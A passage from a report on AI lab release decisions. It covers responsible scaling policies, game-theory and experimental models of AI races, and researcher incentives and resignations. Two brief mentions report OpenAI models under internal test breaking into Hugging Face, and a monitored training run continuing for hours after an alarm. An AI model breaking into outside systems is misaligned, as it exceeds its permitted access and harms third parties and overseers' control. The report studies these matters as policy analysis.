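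One aim of such a promise was to speed up safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, describes the policies as a way to make developers treat risk reduction as urgent. A lab that can't launch until a safeguard works has a strong commercial reason to finish it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unilateral commitment. The company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral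 commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for the most powerful models, where Anthropic's own promises are weakest. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations continuously. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic alignment tests for these models, but does not guarantee safety.

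Anthropic also replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it publishes goals and grades its own progress against them. It hopes the roadmap will maintain the urgency the old commitment created. Anthropic must say publicly if it misses a goal, but the policy does not require it to delay a launch.

### When Anthropic must still wait

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts models as highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The table is based on the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

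| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
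| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or beat that standard | Not necessarily |

These promises leave out the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic has no duty to wait, because it is not in the lead and not all its competitors have strong safety measures. But if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and trust may also have to approve the report.

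The standard of proof also matters. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, but labs keep their best models and much of their testing private. If Anthropic is unsure whether a rival is close behind, it has no duty to wait. Even a lab that reads its own rules honestly may therefore seldom find that they require a delay.

A delay that depends on a lab's lead over its rivals also ends when the lab loses that lead. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. If Anthropic had a similar lead with a highly capable model, it would have at most about that long to make its case for the model's safety, and less if it learned of a competitor's progress sooner.

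Most of these rules don't apply to an ordinary launch. Unless Fable 5.2 counted as highly capable, the only one that applied to it was the promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards, which does not require a delay. Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. The current version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to the company.

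### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). To use it, OpenAI has to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

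OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has released something. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires no such release, because the company no longer promises to reach the industry-wide standard alone. On paper, then, OpenAI has to justify lowering its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to find evidence about its competitors before a duty to delay applies. In practice, OpenAI could define "high-risk" generously, and Anthropic could do more than it promises.

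The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival limits how far its standards could fall, but that limit depends on how protective the rival is. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards a long way and still have the better ones. The main constraint would then be the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

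Google DeepMind made its approach conditional in more general terms. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, saying they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It added that whether it adopted the framework's protocols itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic used similar reasoning a year later. But Google DeepMind did not specify what evidence about its rivals would release it from a safeguard, or promise to tell the public if that happened.

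METR compared twelve policies in December 2025 and found that eight, including those of all three companies, had conditions for halting a model's development. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

### Is the argument for going ahead sound?

Reactions to version 3 were divided. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments it won't follow in practice. But it also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

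*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* attributes the change to commercial pressure, and points out that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened its policy. Version 3 appeared in the month the company raised $30 billion. But Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout this period, so it would have been higher at each revision whatever the reason for the revision. Some revisions also had ordinary explanations. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because, it wrote, the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

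The argument combines two claims. The first is that a lab pausing alone can't remove most of the danger, which is plainly true if its rivals continue. The second, stronger claim is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. For that to happen, the pause would have to make other labs' models more dangerous, adding more risk than it removes.

Suppose five labs each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from about 5% to 4%. Stopping raises the total risk only if the other four then become more than a quarter riskier, perhaps because they lose the benefit of the first lab's safety research or its influence on regulation. If the lab that stops is unusually careful and had been adding only half a point, the total rises if the others become more than an eighth riskier. If it had been adding three points, they would have to become more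 than three quarters riskier.

So the argument is strongest for a lab that adds little risk and has a lot of influence on the others, and it fails for a careless lab with little influence. But every lab can believe it is the careful one, because it knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rivals mostly through their launches and accidents. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

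The argument is also a better reason to continue research than to launch any particular model. A lab that stops training may fall behind within months, but one that only delays a release can keep using the model, studying its safety and training the next one. A long delay could still cost a lab the income that pays for its research, but a company with Anthropic's reserves can't plausibly claim that two more months of testing would make it fall behind the frontier. OpenAI could make that claim more easily because its losses are much larger.

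A lab that justifies a release by pointing to less careful rivals should be able to name the competing model, identify the safeguard that model lacks, and say in advance what would make the lab itself stop. Without those specifics, the argument is an excuse, because it would justify every launch by every lab. Anthropic's rules partly meet this standard. They require the company to explain its reasoning about competitors and to wait when its competitors are careful too. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough. An outside review of its report is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

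Anthropic dropped its commitment before the situation it feared had arisen, when it could have kept the commitment and added an exception for a named competitor's reckless release, as OpenAI did. Anthropic's defenders could reply that such a release would come with little warning, and that investors, customers and staff should know beforehand what the company would really do. That is a good reason to write the exception early, but it doesn't explain why the exception had to be so broad.

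Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A lab could then no longer justify a release by pointing to a less careful rival, because the rival would have to pass the same test.

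## What do game theory and experiments say about racing?

Two labs can both want more testing and still launch without it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when this happens and which changes would prevent it.

### A game with two labs

Suppose labs A and B have finished comparable models, and each must choose between launching now and testing for another eight weeks. If they launch on the same day, they split $10 billion in profit equally. If one launches eight weeks before the other, it earns $8 billion and its rival earns $2 billion. Each model launched without the extra tests has a 10% chance of causing an accident that wipes out both labs' profit, for example by leading a government to ban such models.

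| | B tests | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | $5 billion each | A $1.8 billion, B $7.2 billion |
| **A launches now** | A $7.2 billion, B $1.8 billion | $4.05 billion each |

The table gives expected profits. If only A launches early, it has a 90% chance of keeping its $8 billion, so its expected profit is $7.2 billion. If both launch early, each keeps its $5 billion only if neither model causes an accident. The chance of that is 81%, so each lab's expected profit is $4.05 billion.

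A earns $2.2 billion more by launching now than by testing if it expects B to test, and $2.25 billion more if it expects B to launch now. B faces the same choice, so both launch early and each expects $4.05 billion, compared with the $5 billion each would have expected if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one kind of collective-action problem, in which a group would gain from acting together but each member gains by not doing its part. The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice.

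Liability can remove the dilemma. If a lab that skips the tests must pay for any accident its own model causes, testing becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once the expected payment exceeds $2.25 billion. At a 10% chance of an accident, that means damages of more than $22.5 billion. A lab may be unable to pay that much, which is one reason for the compulsory insurance that Trout proposes. Liability has this effect because the cost falls on the lab responsible. In Tan's *The Suicide Region*, which models a race between countries, a catastrophe that ruins everyone does not affect each player's choice between racing and waiting, but a large enough private liability makes waiting worthwhile again.

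Both labs would also test if the prize for being first were smaller, with the earlier lab earning less than $5.5 billion of the $10 billion. As a rough rule, a lab gains from launching first when the percentage increase in its profit is larger than the added chance of an accident.

The labs could also verify each other's restraint. If B could see A preparing to launch and follow on the same day, A could never earn the $8 billion. It would be choosing between $5 billion for waiting and $4.05 billion for launching. If A's advantage builds evenly over the eight weeks, A still loses by launching early as long as B follows within about three weeks.

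When the danger is much greater, the race becomes a coordination problem, in which each lab wants to do whatever the other does. If each untested model has a 50% chance of causing an accident, a lab whose rival tests expects $4 billion from launching first and $5 billion from testing too. A lab whose rival launches expects $1.25 billion from launching and only $1 billion from testing. A promise to test would solve this problem if both labs believed it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each lab would still gain by breaking the promise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

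Some lab leaders describe their position as a coordination problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

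### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the best-known model of an AI race, which appeared as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can choose any level of caution. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, μ.
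- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when μ is high, capability matters more than dropping precautions.

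When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added risk. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

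Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
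| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" in which one team reduces its precautions, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team gains by reducing them further.

Their most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing chooses a middling level of caution, which can be enough to prevent disaster altogether. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At a μ of 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

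Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it has much the same effect as lower enmity.

### Why more firms can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a budget between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger part of its budget to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

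When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of bringing the winner $100 billion and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning would expect to lose $68 billion, but if it dropped out and the others continued at the same risk, it would expect to lose $80 billion. It would therefore stay in, as would every other firm.

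Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. They make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this, because each firm can do more safety work, and more dangerous when there are more. A cap on computing could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few leading labs.

The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm may benefit from credibly committing to slow down, because its competitors should then slow down too. It also explains that a company might sincerely ask for regulation while racing, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up.

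### When can two firms slow down together?

In the models so far, firms cannot watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, choosing anything from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises.

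Both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when they race side by side than when they keep pace with safety. If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is lower than this, the firms race. If it is higher than (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between these two values, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

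With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would therefore make the firms race at the slower safety speed and rule out permanent racing at the faster one. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms lose less by waiting for it.

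These firms can keep holding back whenever both earn more that way than by racing, because each would see the other speed up and could respond. This result is much more hopeful than that of the two-lab game, in which each lab chooses once without seeing the other's choice. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. If a disaster would also harm millions of other people, society may want a slower pace even when both firms prefer to race.

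Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models until deployment, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazard, the firms can then sustain restraint only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each lab could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

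*Racing to Ruin* adds the problem of trust. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival may be one that will never stop. If trust is too low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Monitoring helps once it is fast enough.

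Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information because they studied a different kind. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals do next, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's conduct. Publishing benchmark scores without any way to check testing or development could give labs more of the dangerous information about rivals' capabilities and little of the useful information about their conduct.

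### How large is each part of the incentive?

Gan tries to quantify the reasons to race by calculating how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay. The calculation covers three labs in the takeoff period, Gan's term for the journey to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.

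A racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. Three parts add up to that figure:

- **Discounting, 0.25 points.** Money that arrives a month later is worth slightly less.
- **Shared hazard, 0.5 points.** A catastrophe would hurt all three labs, but each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.
- **The contest, 7.5 points.** A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

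A rule that bound all three labs would accept the month for 0.25 points, because nobody gains on anyone else when everyone slows down. The difference in outcomes is enormous:

| Arrangement | Computing used for research into stronger models | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
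| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The two figures average 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger cause.

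None of these figures was measured at real labs. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their computing for research, and the 7.5 points is the value needed to reach that target. With a contest half as strong, the labs would use 8% for research and the risk would be 49%. The calculation supports the narrower claim that, under these assumptions, impatience and shared danger alone could not make labs race that fast.

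Gan's results on restraint bear on Anthropic's argument that a careful lab could make the world less safe by pausing alone. When one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is large, though only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. But the strongest version of Anthropic's argument assumes that the lab that pauses is more careful than its rivals and would lose influence over regulation, and neither is true in the model.

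In Gan's ideal form of open source, every lab publishes all its findings about capabilities at once, so none can get ahead. This would slow the labs as much as the common rule. Releasing open weights does much less, because a lab can still keep its methods and its next model private. Real publications also reach labs abroad, which Gan does not account for.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company and competed against one other.

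In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

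Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
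| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who like gambles would choose it at a different rate from others. They found neither effect. The private setback resembles liability in the two-lab game, so the first result suggests that a heavier penalty may not change behaviour much.

The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

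The clearest finding was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which only their opponent had chosen it than after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. In the fullest analysis, the opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Labs in a race to the bottom would respond to their rivals in much the same way.

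The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the participant's first-round choice out of the analysis. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses beforehand.

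The game's rules also gave players a strong incentive to take risks. In a typical nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, choosing Unsafe once carried only a 10% risk of a setback and was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie. A lab rarely gains so much from a launch that puts it only slightly ahead.

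Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk and kept the competition the same. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare people in a race with people working alone, or vary the size of the prize.

### How well do the models fit real labs?

Labs launch models repeatedly, whereas several of these races happen only once, and repetition makes restraint easier. Suppose labs A and B play the two-lab game at every launch, and if A launches early once, B launches early from then on. By launching early, A gains $2.2 billion once but loses $0.95 billion at each later launch. Restraint is therefore more profitable for A if every launch has at least a 70% chance of being followed by another like it. Labs that launch every few months easily meet that condition,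 unless they expect one model to give its owner a permanent lead. This makes restraint most likely to break down just before AI can automate AI research, when Gan's race begins.

Even in a repeated game, B has to notice that A broke the understanding. Outsiders can see when a lab launches a model, but they can't easily tell whether it skipped eight weeks of tests or finished them early. An agreement on dates might also break competition law. Gan suggests distinguishing shared limits on research and shared safety standards from agreements on prices or output.

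Real labs also share the prize, because many businesses pay more than one lab and a new model usually moves only part of their spending. This makes the reward for being first much smaller than the 60% rise in profit in the two-lab game, but labs still have a reason to rush. If launching early raised a lab's profit by 5%, it would increase expected profit as long as skipping tests added less than about five percentage points to the chance of an accident that wiped out the profit. For most launches, the added chance is probably far below that. The finding that labs take too little account of shared danger therefore still holds, but the very high risks in Armstrong and colleagues' table depend on the winner taking everything.

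Some safety work helps a lab release sooner, though most of the game-theory models treat safety as something that slows a lab down. The classifiers on Fable 5, for example, let Anthropic put on general sale a more advanced model than Mythos Preview, which it had withheld. A lab that had built those classifiers sooner could have launched sooner. Safety work does slow a lab down when it adds a week of tests on a finished model or uses chips that could train the next one. Labs may also give up part of any gain in safety by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

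The finding that more competitors mean more danger holds up fairly well. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this when the pool of resources is fixed, and Gan finds it when each new lab brings its own computing power. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception, but it requires teams to know nothing about their rivals, whereas AI companies test each other's models on launch day.

The largest mismatch is that these papers are about developing AI, while this report is about releasing it. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all model a race to build a powerful AI in which no player has to sell anything along the way. In such a race, a lab could obey a ban on releases and still compete at full speed with models it used only internally. Delaying one launch slows the race only if the lab needs the income for research, or if rivals would have learned from the released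 model.

Holding models back can make it harder for labs to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms learn of a rival's progress when it deploys a model, so waiting longer to deploy gives each firm more time to build a hidden lead. Outside inspection of internal models would reduce that problem. The game also assumes that a hidden model does no harm until it is deployed, but in July, OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face.

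## Do researchers and staff push for release or against it?

People inside a lab often disagree about a launch, although game theory usually treats the lab as a single player. Some have worked on the model for a year and own shares that may rise when it comes out, while others write its safety report. Staff have little formal say over a release, although Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust. They mostly influence releases by choosing where to work, what to object to and whether to resign.

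### Why a few researchers matter so much

A frontier lab may employ thousands of people, but a much smaller group decides how to train its models. These researchers know which methods have failed. Labs rarely publish that information, and a wrong choice can waste months of computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers. At that rate, a researcher who made the work 1% more efficient would save the company about $130 million a year. A lab can therefore offer one researcher pay that looks absurd and still save money.

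Money is only one of the things that attract such people, and some of the others have little to do with selling a model.

| What attracts researchers | Does it favour release? | Directly, or through the company's value? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Usually, because the money comes from sales or from investors who expect sales | Through the company's value and income |
| Access to computing | Over time, since sales pay for chips, but customers use chips that researchers want now | Both |
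| Good colleagues | Slightly, because a successful launch helps a lab hire more of them | Mostly directly |
| Mission | Either way, depending on whether a person thinks wider access or more testing does more good | Directly |
| Visible results | Usually, though a paper or a limited release can also bring recognition | Directly |
| Shares that staff can sell | Yes for people about to sell, less so for those who would still own them after an accident | Through the company's value |

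A lab can offer researchers computing power and interesting work without releasing anything. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, on 27 July 2026. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元. Researchers in that field need strong internal models and many chips, and a public launch can leave them with fewer chips.

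### The hiring contest

Meta sharply raised pay for AI researchers in 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI group. In June Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years.

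High pay did not stop people from changing jobs in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed. Google also lost Noam Shazeer, co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. 新智元 remarks that Anthropic easily assembled the kind of team Meta had spent a fortune on.

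These moves can add to the pressure to release. A researcher who changes employers must leave documents behind but still remembers which methods worked, so the old lab's lead may shrink. If it shrinks by two months, the lab in the earlier example loses about $1 billion in profit.

Shares now make up much of what staff stand to gain. OpenAI's stock pay in the third quarter of 2026 equaled about 26% of its revenue. At Anthropic's offer price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees besides the founders held at least $100 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. That is roughly one in nine of the company's 5,300 staff. Because the largest stakes raise the average, a typical employee probably owns far less than that.

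An employee with $40 million in shares who sold a tenth of them on the first day would still hold $36 million, and a 10% fall in the price would then cost that person $3.6 million. Such an employee has good reason to want an impressive launch before the next chance to sell, but also to fear a disaster before then. Few employees can change a launch date, so the incentive matters most for the managers who can.

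According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Axios reported in August that Amodei was worried about staff who come for the money, and Anthropic began asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may put off some people, but candidates who want the shares can work out the answer Anthropic wants.

### What Amodei asks new hires to do

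Amodei also tries to use recruitment to change rivals. In a blog post on 30 November 2026, he wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which one. At a conference in 2024, he said that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

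This is a plausible way for staff to favour caution without resigning or confronting anyone. A rival that loses a researcher worth $130 million a year because it has no safety team has a commercial reason to create one. According to Fore, Amodei says rivals have often taken a closer look at Anthropic's policies, but he is Anthropic's chief executive and the company benefits from the story. The practice also works only for things candidates can see from outside, such as a safety team or a published policy. They usually can't see whether a lab spent two extra weeks testing a model before launch. And if candidates increasingly choose Anthropic for its shares, their honest feedback would give rivals a reason to raise pay.

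### The share sale of November 2023

OpenAI's staff had far more power when they acted together, as they did after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Employees were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's valuation in early 2023, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and the sale went ahead.

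Staff had a strong financial reason to sign, but they had other reasons too. The board had barely explained itself, many employees were loyal to Altman, and refusing would have been awkward when nearly everyone else had signed. About half the staff had joined that year and probably had few shares ready to sell, so the share sale cannot explain every signature. Still, a board that wanted to stop a launch shortly before a share sale should expect similar resistance.

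### Staff who objected in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research on the first stage of training, initially at OpenAI. In a public thread, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that the thread had 104 million views.

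According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its safety reputation, and told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt before the stock market listing. State of AI finds this unlikely, because the banks selling the shares would not have wanted such headlines.

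The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that such support from serving staff set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about the systems labs are working towards. To address that worry, a lab would have to change what it trains, because withholding models from release would not be enough.

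David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on launches. Robinson led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he believes is needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

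Robinson blamed the culture more than individuals. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Staff were so busy rushing that they seldom had time to consider major changes. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), which summarises the essay, also reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Robinson concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company.

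### The three dismissals at OpenAI

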